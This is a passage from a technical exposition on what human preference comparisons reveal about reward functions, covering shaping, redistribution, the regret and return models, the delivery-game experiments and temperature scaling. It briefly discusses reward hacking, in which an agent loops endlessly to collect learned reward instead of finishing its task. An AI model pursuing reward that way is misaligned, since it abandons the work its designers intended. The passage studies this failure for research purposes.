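If D is a constant d, this equation requires d = c(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ). To show that D must be this constant, let E(x) = D(x) − d. Subtracting d from both sides of the equation gives E(x₀) = γⁿE(xₙ). Repeating this step along any trajectory gives E(x₀) = γᵐⁿE(xₘₙ) for every m. There are only finitely many transitions, so E is bounded and the right-hand side tends to 0 as m grows. The left-hand side does not depend on m, so E(x₀) = 0. Any possible transition can serve as x₀, so D = d on all of them.

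Conversely, adding d to every reward raises the return of every fragment of length n by d(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which cancels when two fragments of the same length are compared. When there are no terminal states, adding d is the same as shaping with a constant potential, so constant potentials survive, and they are the only ones that do. Even one comparison between fragments of different lengths would rule them out, because the offset would change the two returns by different amounts.

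In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study data of this kind, mostly without discounting. They point out that adding a constant c to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, because it adds c times the clip length to both returns, but that it can change which policies are optimal if episodes can end early.

A terminal state removes the offset if clips may continue past the end of an episode. A clip that lies entirely in the terminal state has return 0 under both reward functions, so the offset c must be 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless zero-reward transitions at the terminal state as one remedy when the learned function contains an arbitrary constant.

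This padding makes a large difference in the five-state environment. When clips have two transitions and padding is allowed, the clip from B to T and then around the loop reveals the reward for leaving B, and similar clips reveal the rewards for leaving W and L. The clips that begin in A then fix the remaining three rewards. Without padding, the only clips of length two go from A through W to T and from A through L to T. Comparing them fixes only the difference between their returns, which leaves five degrees of freedom in the six rewards.

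Discounting also affects which reward changes leave preferences the same. Suppose an agent can only go back and forth between two states, X and Y, and people compare clips of two transitions. If all rewards are 0, they are indifferent between the clip that starts in X and the one that starts in Y. Now change the reward for going from X to Y to 1 and the reward for going back to −1. Without discounting, both clips still have return 0, so preferences don't change even though the reward change is not a uniform offset. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so a person prefers the first clip with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. With γ = 0.99, that probability is only 0.505. It would take about 10,000 comparisons for the standard error to be as small as that deviation from ½, so when the discount factor is close to 1, a realistic data set is too small to detect a difference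 that exists in theory.

Without discounting, the overlapping fragments imply only that D(x₀) = D(xₙ). This still makes D constant if any transition can follow any other exactly n steps later, as may happen in a well-connected environment. In periodic environments, like the one with X and Y, D can vary, so more reward functions can give the same preferences.

The simplest clips contain a single transition. Preferences between them determine the difference in reward between any two possible transitions. But as Knox and colleagues note, the discount factor γ then has no effect on the choices. A learner who does not already know γ cannot infer it from such data, and may need it to find the best policy.

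The table gives the results for all of these comparison sets. Its last column shows how many of the six rewards' degrees of freedom remain undetermined in the five-state environment. In the first row, episodes start only in A.

| What people compare | Potentials that survive | Transitions whose rewards stay arbitrary | Free numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories, one starting state | All | Unreachable | 4 |
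| Full trajectories, across several starting states | Those with the same value at every starting state | Unreachable | 3 |
| Full trajectories, only within a shared starting state | All | Unreachable | 4 |
| All fragments from starting states, including empty ones | None | Unreachable | 0 |
| All fragments from any state, including empty ones | None | Impossible | 0 |
| All fragments of one length, γ below 1, no terminal states | Constant ones, which add the same number to every reward | Impossible | Does not apply, as T is terminal (0 with padding) |

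## Why reward can no longer be moved between possible outcomes of an action

In every row of that table, the only reward changes that preserve the preferences are potential shaping and masks. S′-redistribution is missing because it can change the preferences. For example, replacing the rewards of 4 and −4 for the two outcomes of "risk" with 0 and 0 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but with β = 1 it lowers the probability of preferring win to safe from 0.953 to 0.269.

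### Policies depend only on expected rewards

The Q-function of a policy π gives, for each state s and action a, the expected return of an agent that takes a in s and follows π afterwards. The value function V gives the expected return of an agent that follows π from the start. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the reward matters only through its mean, r̄(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′)]. In the example, Q(A, safe) = 1 and Q(A, risk) = 0, however the reward for "risk" is redistributed.

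Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and colleagues states that the Q-function of a known policy determines R up to S′-redistribution. For given mean rewards the Bellman equation has only one solution, so a redistribution cannot change Q. Conversely, anyone who knows Q, π and the dynamics can average Q over the policy's actions to get V, and then solve for the mean reward:

r̄(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(S′)].

Two reward functions with the same Q therefore have the same mean rewards, which by definition means they differ by S′-redistribution. The theorem also covers the optimal Q-function.

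S′-redistribution also leaves unchanged anything that can be computed from a Q-function, including the values of policies, their ranking and the set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate consider this natural for models of behaviour in general, since a redistribution does not change the expected value of any policy in any state. Their argument assumes indifference to risk. An agent that disliked variation in its return would have more reason to avoid "risk" when the outcomes give rewards of 10 and −10 than when both give 0.

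### What demonstrations leave open

A person can show what they want by acting in the environment instead of comparing trajectories. A common model of such demonstrations is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)). Here A*(s,a) is the optimal advantage, the expected return of the action minus that of the best action in that state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones.

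In state A, "safe" has advantage 0 and "risk" has advantage −1. With β = 1, the demonstrator picks "safe" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731, whether the outcomes of "risk" have rewards 4 and −4 or 0 and 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines R up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither transformation changes the policy, because both preserve the advantages. S′-redistribution doesn't change Q, and potential shaping lowers Q(s,a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in s.

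Two reward functions, R and R′, with the same policy can differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The best action in each state has advantage 0, so any action's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the best action's, divided by β. R and R′ therefore have the same optimal advantages, and their optimal Q-functions can differ only by V(s) − V′(s), where V and V′ are the optimal values under R and R′. Shaping R with the potential Φ(s) = V(s) − V′(s) gives a reward function with the same optimal Q-function as R′, so by Theorem 3.1 the shaped reward function and R′ differ by S′-redistribution.

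In the five-state environment, A is the only state with a choice, so demonstrations determine only one number, the advantage of −1. This leaves five of the six degrees of freedom in the rewards undetermined. Four are the potentials at A, B, W and L, and the fifth is how the reward for "risk" is split between landing in W and landing in L. Comparisons of full trajectories also determine the difference between the potentials at A and B, which the previous section discussed, and the split between W and L, so only three degrees of freedom remain.

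### How luck enters a comparison

A Q-function averages over what might happen after an action, but a trajectory contains only what did happen. The win trajectory contains the reward of 4 and no trace of the −4 that was equally likely. Changing both rewards to 0 has these effects when β = 1:

| Event | Rewards 4 and −4 | Rewards 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator picks "safe" in A | 0.731 | 0.731 |
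| Person prefers win to safe | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| Person prefers loss to safe | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| Person prefers win to loss | 0.9997 | 0.5 |

The effect remains when we average over the coin. If the coin decides each time whether the person sees win or loss next to safe, they prefer the risky trajectory with probability ½(0.953 + 0.007) = 0.480 under the original rewards and 0.269 under the new ones. The average return of the risky trajectory is 0 in both cases, but the logistic curve is not a straight line, so averaging the choice probabilities gives a different result from applying the curve to the average return.

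A short calculation separates luck from the rest of the return. Define the luck of a transition as the amount by which it turned out better than expected:

luck = R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a),

where V and Q now belong to an optimal policy. For any given state and action, luck has mean zero. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A*(s,a), each reward equals V(s) − γV(s′) + A*(s,a) + luck. When we add these up along a trajectory with discounting, the values cancel as in a telescoping sum, except for the value of the starting state:

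G(ξ) = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗA*(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ luckₜ.

| Trajectory | Value of the start | Advantage of the actions | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Win | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Potential shaping changes only the value of the start, and S′-redistribution changes only the luck. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations depend only on the advantages, so neither transformation affects them. Comparisons depend on the sum of the start value, the advantages and the luck. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) derive a similar decomposition for agents that also receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. They count the draw of the starting state as luck too.

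The next section covers the evidence on whether people give credit for luck. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that a measure of decision quality predicts people's choices better than summed reward does.

The result would also be different if people compared policies instead of single trajectories. If they applied the logistic rule to expected returns, they would prefer "always choose risk" to "always choose safe" with probability σ(0 − 1) ≈ 0.269, no matter how the reward was split between W and L. Skalse and Abate show in general that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive linear scaling.

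Comparing averages is still not enough to hide a redistribution. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* considers preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, ranked by expected return. If the person may compare any distributions, one of them can consist entirely of wins, and its expected return changes with the reward for landing in W. Skalse and colleagues find that S′-redistribution can change these preferences too. A redistribution stays hidden only if every distribution contains wins and losses in the proportions the environment produces.

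### Why no redistribution goes unnoticed

In the example, adding x to the reward for landing in W and subtracting x from the reward for landing in L changes the log-odds of win over safe from 3 to 3 + x, so any x other than 0 is detectable. In larger environments, the theorem about full trajectories rules out a redistribution that leaves every comparison unchanged, because such a redistribution would have to be a potential shaping as well.

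Suppose that R′ comes from R by S′-redistribution and that both give the same choice probabilities for all pairs of possible trajectories from starting states. Because the probabilities agree, there is a potential Φ with

R′(s,a,s′) − R(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every reachable transition. Because R′ is a redistribution of R, the mean of this difference over the outcomes of any action must be zero. So for every action in every reachable state,

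γE[Φ(S′)] = Φ(s).

Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ on the reachable states, and let s be a reachable state where |Φ(s)| = M. Every state that can follow s is also reachable, so Φ is between −M and M at each of them, and so is its average over them. The equation then gives M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be 0, so Φ is 0 on all reachable states and R′ equals R on all reachable transitions.

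The only redistributions that survive are changes to unreachable transitions, such as the impossible one from A to W by "safe".

The proof assumes finitely many states so that a largest value M exists, but it does not require Φ to have the same value at every starting state. It therefore also holds when people compare only trajectories that share a starting state, in which case Φ can be any potential.

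A redistribution still changes some comparisons after a shaping is added to it. If the combination left every comparison unchanged, it would itself be a shaping on the reachable transitions. The redistribution would then be the difference between two shapings, which is also a shaping, and by the same proof it would be zero on those transitions. Shaping moves reward along a branch, for instance from landing in W to leaving it, which leaves comparisons of full trajectories unchanged. Redistribution moves reward across branches, from the trajectories through W to those through L, which changes some of those comparisons.

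Skalse and Abate give another proof that the only change both transformations can make is to add zero. If a reward function is both a shaping and a redistribution of the all-zero reward, then every policy has value 0 in every state, because the reward is a redistribution, and value −Φ(s) in state s, because it is a shaping. Hence Φ(s) = 0 everywhere.

Redistribution and shaping do not overlap, so we can add the degrees of freedom that each leaves open. Consider an environment with 10 states, 4 actions in each, 2 possible outcomes per action, a single starting state and no terminal states, in which every state is reachable. It has 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 rewards on possible transitions. Redistribution leaves 40 degrees of freedom open, one for each state-action pair, and shaping leaves 10. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations therefore leave 50 open and fix 30, while comparisons leave 10 open and fix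 70. In this environment, most of the extra information from comparisons is about how reward is split between outcomes, which matters if the reward is later used where those outcomes have different probabilities.

A Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution, and comparisons of full trajectories determine it up to shaping and changes to unreachable transitions. Because these ambiguities do not overlap, a learner with both the Q-function and the comparisons would know the reward of every reachable transition. In the example, Q determines the mean reward of "risk" and the rewards for leaving A by "safe" and for leaving B, W and L. One comparison between win and loss then determines how the reward of "risk" is split between those two outcomes.

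### When the two kinds of data agree

With deterministic dynamics, each action in each state has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions, and luck is always 0. Suppose that "risk" always led to W, still with reward 4, and that episodes always started in A. The demonstrator would pick "risk" with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.953, and a person comparing win with safe would prefer win with the same probability. From either kind of data, one could learn only that "risk" is worth 3 more than "safe".

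Chance also has no effect on comparisons if the trajectory does not record its result. Suppose W and L were a single state, and a hidden coin flip determined whether entering it gave a reward of 4 or −4. A person who sees only states and actions could at best judge the trajectory by its expected reward of 0. Skalse and colleagues discuss random rewards like this and conclude that comparisons based on expected returns cannot distinguish reward distributions with the same mean.

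Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action also rules out S′-redistribution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this common assumption, as does Kang (2026) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, which shows that a standard economic model of repeated choices and a standard machine-learning model of demonstrations predict the same behaviour. A reward function R(s,a) has no separate values for different outcomes, so S′-redistribution cannot change it, and the Q-function of a known policy uniquely determines it.

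A task designer can usually satisfy the assumption by adding states that record what happened. But Skalse and colleagues point out that the assumption may be false as a claim about what a person values. The data may also not include the added states.

An appendix to their paper goes further and remarks that, with rewards of this restricted kind, Boltzmann policies have the same invariances as Boltzmann comparisons between trajectories. Under stochastic dynamics this is not correct, and the five-state environment provides a counterexample. Consider two reward functions that depend only on state and action:

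| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" in A | 1 | 1 |
| "Risk" in A | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving W | 4/0.9 ≈ 4.44 | 0 |
| Leaving L | −4/0.9 ≈ −4.44 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, the expected return of "risk" is 0 and that of "safe" is 1, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks "safe" with probability 0.731. But the win trajectory has a return of 4 under the first function and 0 under the second, so the probability of preferring it to the safe trajectory is 0.953 under the first and 0.269 under the second, the same two numbers as at the start of this section. Even with the restricted rewards, the return of "risk" still depends on luck under the first function, because landing in W is better than landing in L.

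The remark overlooks what happens when one applies shaping and redistribution together. Shaping alone usually makes the reward depend on s′, through the term γΦ(s′). A redistribution can then replace this term with its mean, which gives

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

Skalse and Abate point out that this combination stays within the restricted set for every potential Φ, even though redistribution alone cannot change the reward within that set. The combination also preserves the Boltzmann-rational policy. In the table, the potential is 4.44 at W, −4.44 at L and 0 elsewhere.

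Comparisons allow fewer changes than demonstrations. The shaped reward must not depend on s′, so Φ must be equal at all possible outcomes of any one action. In the five-state environment, this requires Φ(W) = Φ(L) as well as Φ(A) = Φ(B). Demonstrations leave four degrees of freedom in the five rewards, and comparisons leave two. Demonstrations still fix one number and comparisons three, as they did before the restriction.

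With deterministic dynamics this objection disappears, since each action has a single outcome, but the remark still needs two conditions. The first is a single starting state, because comparisons that connect several starting states force Φ to be equal at those states, whereas policies allow any potential. The second is that the demonstrations are recorded as trajectories from starting states. A complete policy also specifies what the demonstrator would do in states that no episode reaches, and neither demonstrated trajectories nor comparisons of full trajectories give any information about those states. Under these conditions, the two kinds of data determine the same equivalence class, whether or not the reward may depend on s′.

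## Whether people compare returns or the quality of decisions

Comparisons reveal how the reward for "risk" divides between winning and losing only if the person comparing gives credit for luck. Someone who asks which trajectory shows better decisions would ignore the coin, because the agent makes the same choice in the win and loss trajectories. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare trajectories roughly this way. If they are right, comparisons reveal much less about the reward than the results so far suggest.

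### The regret model

The regret of a transition is the expected return that the agent gives up by its choice of action. It equals V(s) − Q(s,a), where V and Q belong to an optimal policy, so it is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The regret of a fragment is the sum over its transitions (with discounting, step t has weight γᵗ). In the regret model, a person prefers fragment 1 to fragment 2 with probability

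σ(β(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Knox and colleagues motivate the regret model with a task in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps in the wrong direction. Both clips have return −2, so a person who compares returns would be equally likely to choose either. Most people would presumably choose the first clip, as the regret model predicts.

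In the five-state environment, "risk" has regret 1 and every other action has regret 0. With β = 1, the two models give these probabilities:

| Comparison | Person compares returns | Person compares regret |
|---|---|---|
| Win over safe | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| Loss over safe | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| Win over loss | 0.9997 | 0.5 |
| Safe over B | 0.731 | 0.5 |

Win and loss are now equally good, because both follow from the same action. Safe and B also tie, since the agent makes no mistake in either.

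### What regret-based choices leave open

Under the regret model, choices between fragments depend on R only through the optimal advantage A*, and they determine A* completely. If the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, the fragment's regret is −A*(s,a). A fragment of the same length that is optimal throughout has regret 0, so the log-odds of preferring it to the first fragment are −βA*(s,a). Comparing all fragments of any one length therefore gives the advantage of every action in every state.

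Skalse and colleagues show that the optimal advantage function determines R up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Comparisons based on this function therefore cannot detect either transformation, although comparisons of returns can largely detect both. The potential may take different values at different starting states, and reward may move between W and L as long as its mean stays the same.

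If people compare only full trajectories from starting states, their preferences also don't reveal changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. The rest of the argument still holds, because two trajectories can share their first n steps and then differ in a single action, which gives log-odds of βγⁿA*(s,a).

Boltzmann-rational demonstrations narrow the reward function down to this same class. For instance, if the agent acts optimally after taking action a or b in state s, a person who compares regret prefers a to b with odds exp(β(A*(s,a) − A*(s,b))), the same odds with which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks a over b. In the example, regret comparisons therefore reveal only the advantage of −1 for "risk", as demonstrations do.

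The loss does not matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy. Knox and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits the regret-based choices has the right optimal policies, even if the learner must also infer the discount factor. The proof uses little more than the fact that only fragments made up entirely of optimal actions have regret 0. The optimal actions are therefore the ones in the most preferred fragments.

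### The delivery experiment

Choices alone cannot always show which model a person follows. A person who compares returns would produce every probability in the regret column above if, for them, "risk" had reward −1 however the coin fell and everything else had reward 0. In general, a person who compares returns under the reward function A* chooses with the same probabilities as one who compares regret under R. But a person who compares regret cannot always match one who compares returns, because no reward function can make them prefer win to loss.

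An experimenter can get around this by teaching people the rewards first. Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. The instructions gave these rewards in dollars, and people practised driving the van before they judged anything.

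Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths on a 10 × 10 map. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They gave each model the true rewards, fitted only a scale factor, and measured how well it predicted held-out choices. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

| Model | Loss on held-out choices |
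|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to giving the observed answer a typical probability of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. Regret predicts better than return, but neither predicts individual choices very well.

The researchers also used the choices to learn reward functions and computed the best policy for each. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return model's performance, and without that batch its policies did worse than random ones.

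This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to favour the path that improved the van's prospects more. But it is not evidence about luck, because every move in the game had a certain outcome. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a fragment is simply

V(s₀) − (G + γⁿV(sₙ)),

the value of the first state minus what the agent collected and what it could still collect. For full trajectories that share a starting state, V(s₀) is the same for both and the last term vanishes, so regret and return predict the same choices. The two models could disagree in the delivery game only because the clips were short or began in different places.

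### Steering people towards one model

If people can compare in either way, an experimenter might be able to choose which way they use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions in the same delivery game, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One displayed each path's return or regret next to it, which is possible only when the experimenter already knows the rewards. Another trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. The mildest changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

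The table shows how often people picked the path with the higher return or the lower regret, first in an untreated control group and then in a group steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Higher return | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

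All the changes are statistically significant except the last one, which tested the effect of a question about decision-making. In each control group, regret predicted more choices than return did, which agrees with the earlier experiment. People trained to use regret also agreed with the rule they had learned more often than people trained to use return (average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 out of 7).

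Training people in the delivery game and then testing them in a new spaceship game gave mixed results. Agreement with the return rule rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, while agreement with the regret rule stayed at about 73%. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

The groups in the training and question experiments were small, and the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation even though each person made about 50 choices. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. The large effects of showing and training are probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

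A follow-up experiment did include luck. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel, so that a good decision could end badly. They compared regret with a score that keeps the luck in, which they call the change in expected return:

G + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀).

In the terms of the previous section, regret counts only the advantages of the actions, and this score also counts the luck. Among the 10 people who answered the neutral question, the score that includes luck predicted 67.8% of choices and regret predicted 65.9%. That difference is far too small to show whether people give credit for luck when they compare trajectories. Rewording the question did not help much. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret to 61.2%, and asking which path people would prefer to start with raised agreement with the score that includes luck to only 69.4%.

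### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Most reward learning assumes that people compare returns, and fits a function g of single transitions to their choices. If the assumption is right, g approximates the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that if people compare regret instead, the same procedure finds the optimal advantage.

In the five-state environment, the learner would assign −1 to both outcomes of "risk" and 0 to every other transition. This function belongs to the regret-based equivalence class of the true reward. Shaping with Φ = V changes the rewards for leaving A from 1, 4 and −4 to 0, 3 and −5, and redistribution then replaces the 3 and −5 with their mean, −1. The resulting function badly misdescribes what the person wants to happen, because under it W and L are equally good.

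Using the advantage function g as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The best action in every state has advantage 0 and no action has a positive one, so no policy can collect more than 0, and an agent collects 0 by always picking the action with the highest g. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead, and the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In simulations, agents also learned faster from the advantage function than from the true reward. The paper suggests that this may explain why methods based on returns work well in practice even though people's choices fit the return model poorly.

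However, a learned g only approximates A*, and its highest value in a state may not be exactly 0. If the values of g around a loop add up to more than 0, an agent that treats g as a reward and doesn't discount can repeat the loop to collect reward forever, and will never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should keep going. The researchers ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated g as a reward with agents that picked the action with the highest g. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

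The opposite mistake can be worse. Suppose "risk" earns 2 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Its expected return is −8.2, far below the 1 that "safe" earns. A person who compares returns prefers the winning trajectory to the safe one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731 and practically never prefers the losing one. If the risky trajectories they see are sampled with these probabilities, they prefer the risky trajectory about 0.9 × 0.731 ≈ 66% of the time. A learner that assumes these choices reflect regret would conclude that "risk" is the better action.

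### When luck should count

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people prefer good decisions to lucky ones, and so might disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it won. They suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome. Which is preferable depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to learn which outcomes a person wants, luck should count, because winning is better than losing.

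Comparisons of returns also carry more information than comparisons of regret, at least in the idealised setting with unlimited data. Win is worth 3 more than safe, and loss is worth 5 less. If we know that the coin is fair, we can average these numbers to get −1, the advantage of "risk", but we can't recover 3 and −5 from −1. In general, any change to the reward function that doesn't affect comparisons of returns between full trajectories doesn't affect comparisons of regret either.

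Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements about both return and regret, since the first reveal that winning a lottery is better than losing it and the second that buying the ticket was a mistake. Judgements about regret would add nothing if we had exact choice probabilities, full trajectories and known odds, but they could help with real data. For example, comparing the returns of equal-length clips without discounting leaves a constant added to the reward undetermined, and regret-based choices reveal that constant whenever it affects which actions are best. Knox and colleagues' theoretical argument against the return model relies on that problem, on the unknown discount factor in one-step clips, and on noiseless choices, which the next section covers.

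Another objection to the regret model is that people may not know what the best decision was. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person watching a robot search for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the person's choices reflect true regret would infer that the left edge itself is valuable.

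Marklund and Van Roy instead score a fragment by its return plus the person's estimate of the rewards that will follow. The learner fits the reward and the estimates separately, so a false belief about the grid affects the estimates and not the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a variant in which the person estimates how well the agent they are watching will continue, so they don't need to know the optimal policy. Luck affects the score in all of these models, because the score depends on the rewards the agent actually received and the state it reached.

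Looking ahead in this way hides information about the reward that short fragments would otherwise reveal. A potential of 10 at W raises the return of the fragment from A to W from 4 to 13, but a person who correctly expects the −10 that comes next would still score it 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4. If people look ahead correctly, fragments from the starting states reveal no more about the reward than full trajectories do.

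## Temperature, scale and what the noise reveals

The logistic rule multiplies the difference between two trajectories' returns or regrets by β. The results so far assume that the learner knows β, but in practice it rarely does. Knox and colleagues mostly omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β.

### An assumed temperature sets the unit of reward

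The probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)) depends only on the product of β and the difference in return. A person with the example's rewards and β = 1 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as a person with doubled rewards and β = ½.

Suppose the learner assumes a value β̂. It then divides the log-odds by β̂ instead of β, so every learned difference in return is β/β̂ times the true one. With a true β of 1, the results are:

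| Difference in return | Learned with β̂ = ½ | Learned with β̂ = 1 | Learned with β̂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win minus safe | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Safe minus B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe minus loss | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Setting β̂ to 1 is thus a choice of unit, where one unit of reward is the difference at which the person picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time.

To find β, the learner needs at least one difference in return from another source. If we know that safe is worth 1 more than B, and the person prefers safe with log-odds of 0.5, then β is 0.5. In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues could fit a scale factor because they had taught people the rewards. A learner that starts without knowing the rewards can't do this.

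Suppose that R with β and R′ with β′ give the same choice probabilities. Their log-odds agree, so β′ times any difference in G′ equals β times the same difference in G. Hence

G′(ξ) = (β/β′)G(ξ) − k

for some constant k and every possible trajectory ξ from a starting state. By the lemma behind the main theorem, R′ then comes from (β/β′)R by k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. Conversely, multiplying R by any positive number c and dividing β by c changes no probability.

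When β is unknown, the equivalence class therefore gains only positive linear scaling. In the five-state environment, this raises the number of free parameters from three to four. The data still determine two ratios: win is four times as far above B as safe is, and loss is as far below B as win is above it.

### The same class from choices between lotteries

The same class also arises from data without noise. Suppose a person compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over possible trajectories from starting states, and always prefers the one with the higher expected return. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.12 that two reward functions then give the same preferences exactly when they differ by some combination of k-initial shaping, a positive scale factor and changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

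To see how such choices reveal sizes, offer the person either the safe trajectory for certain or a lottery that gives win with probability p and loss otherwise. The person is indifferent when

4p − 4(1 − p) = 1,

which gives p = 0.625. The safe trajectory is therefore five eighths of the way from loss to win. In the same way, the B trajectory is halfway, because the person is indifferent between it and the lottery at p = 0.5.

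Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by a positive number, leaves both of these positions unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other change to the utilities preserves all preferences between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues show that adding the constant corresponds to k-initial shaping of the reward, and multiplying corresponds to scaling it.

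Noisy choices between single trajectories also determine this position. The log-odds of choosing safe over loss are 5β and those of choosing win over loss are 8β, so their ratio is 0.625 for any β. How often a person makes mistakes therefore gives the same information as the odds at which someone who makes no mistakes would accept a gamble.

### When the scale matters

An agent that only maximises expected return can ignore the scale, since positive linear scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

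The scale does matter if the agent also gets a bonus, with weight λ, for entropy (acting unpredictably). In state A of the example, such an agent picks "safe" with probability σ(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in expected return between "safe" and "risk". The true gap is 1, so with λ = 1 the probability is 0.731. A learner that assumed β̂ = 2 would have halved the gap, and the probability would fall to σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. Halving λ as well would restore the original behaviour, so anyone who tunes λ by watching the agent can correct for a wrong scale without noticing it.

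A penalty for departing from a reference policy works in the same way. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the agent then picks each action with probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(Q/λ). If the reference policy chooses evenly between "safe" and "risk", the two probabilities are again 0.731 and 0.622. (Direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models that a later section covers, builds this weight into the comparison formula.)

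Scale also matters when someone adds another reward to the learned one. Suppose "safe" uses energy, and a designer subtracts 0.8 from its reward for that. With the true rewards, "safe" is still better by 0.2. With the halved rewards, its advantage of 0.5 is smaller than the penalty, so the agent switches to "risk". The error in β̂ changes the optimal policy here, even though the learned reward alone gave the right one.

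Adding up several people's learned rewards is unreliable for the same reason. Suppose one person values "safe" over "risk" by 1 and has β = 2, while another values "risk" over "safe" by 2 and has β = ½. The sum of their true rewards favours "risk" by 1. If the learner assumes β̂ = 1 for both, it learns a gap of 2 for the first person and 1 for the second, so the sum of the learned rewards favours "safe" by 1. The learned sum gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

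Knox and colleagues also note that the function the learner minimises may include terms besides the fit to the choices, such as a penalty on large rewards. Rescaling the reward would change that penalty but changing β̂ would not, so the two would no longer be interchangeable.

### When people differ in β

Data sets usually pool answers from many people, some of whom choose more consistently than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each person k a separate βₖ, which is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse trajectory.

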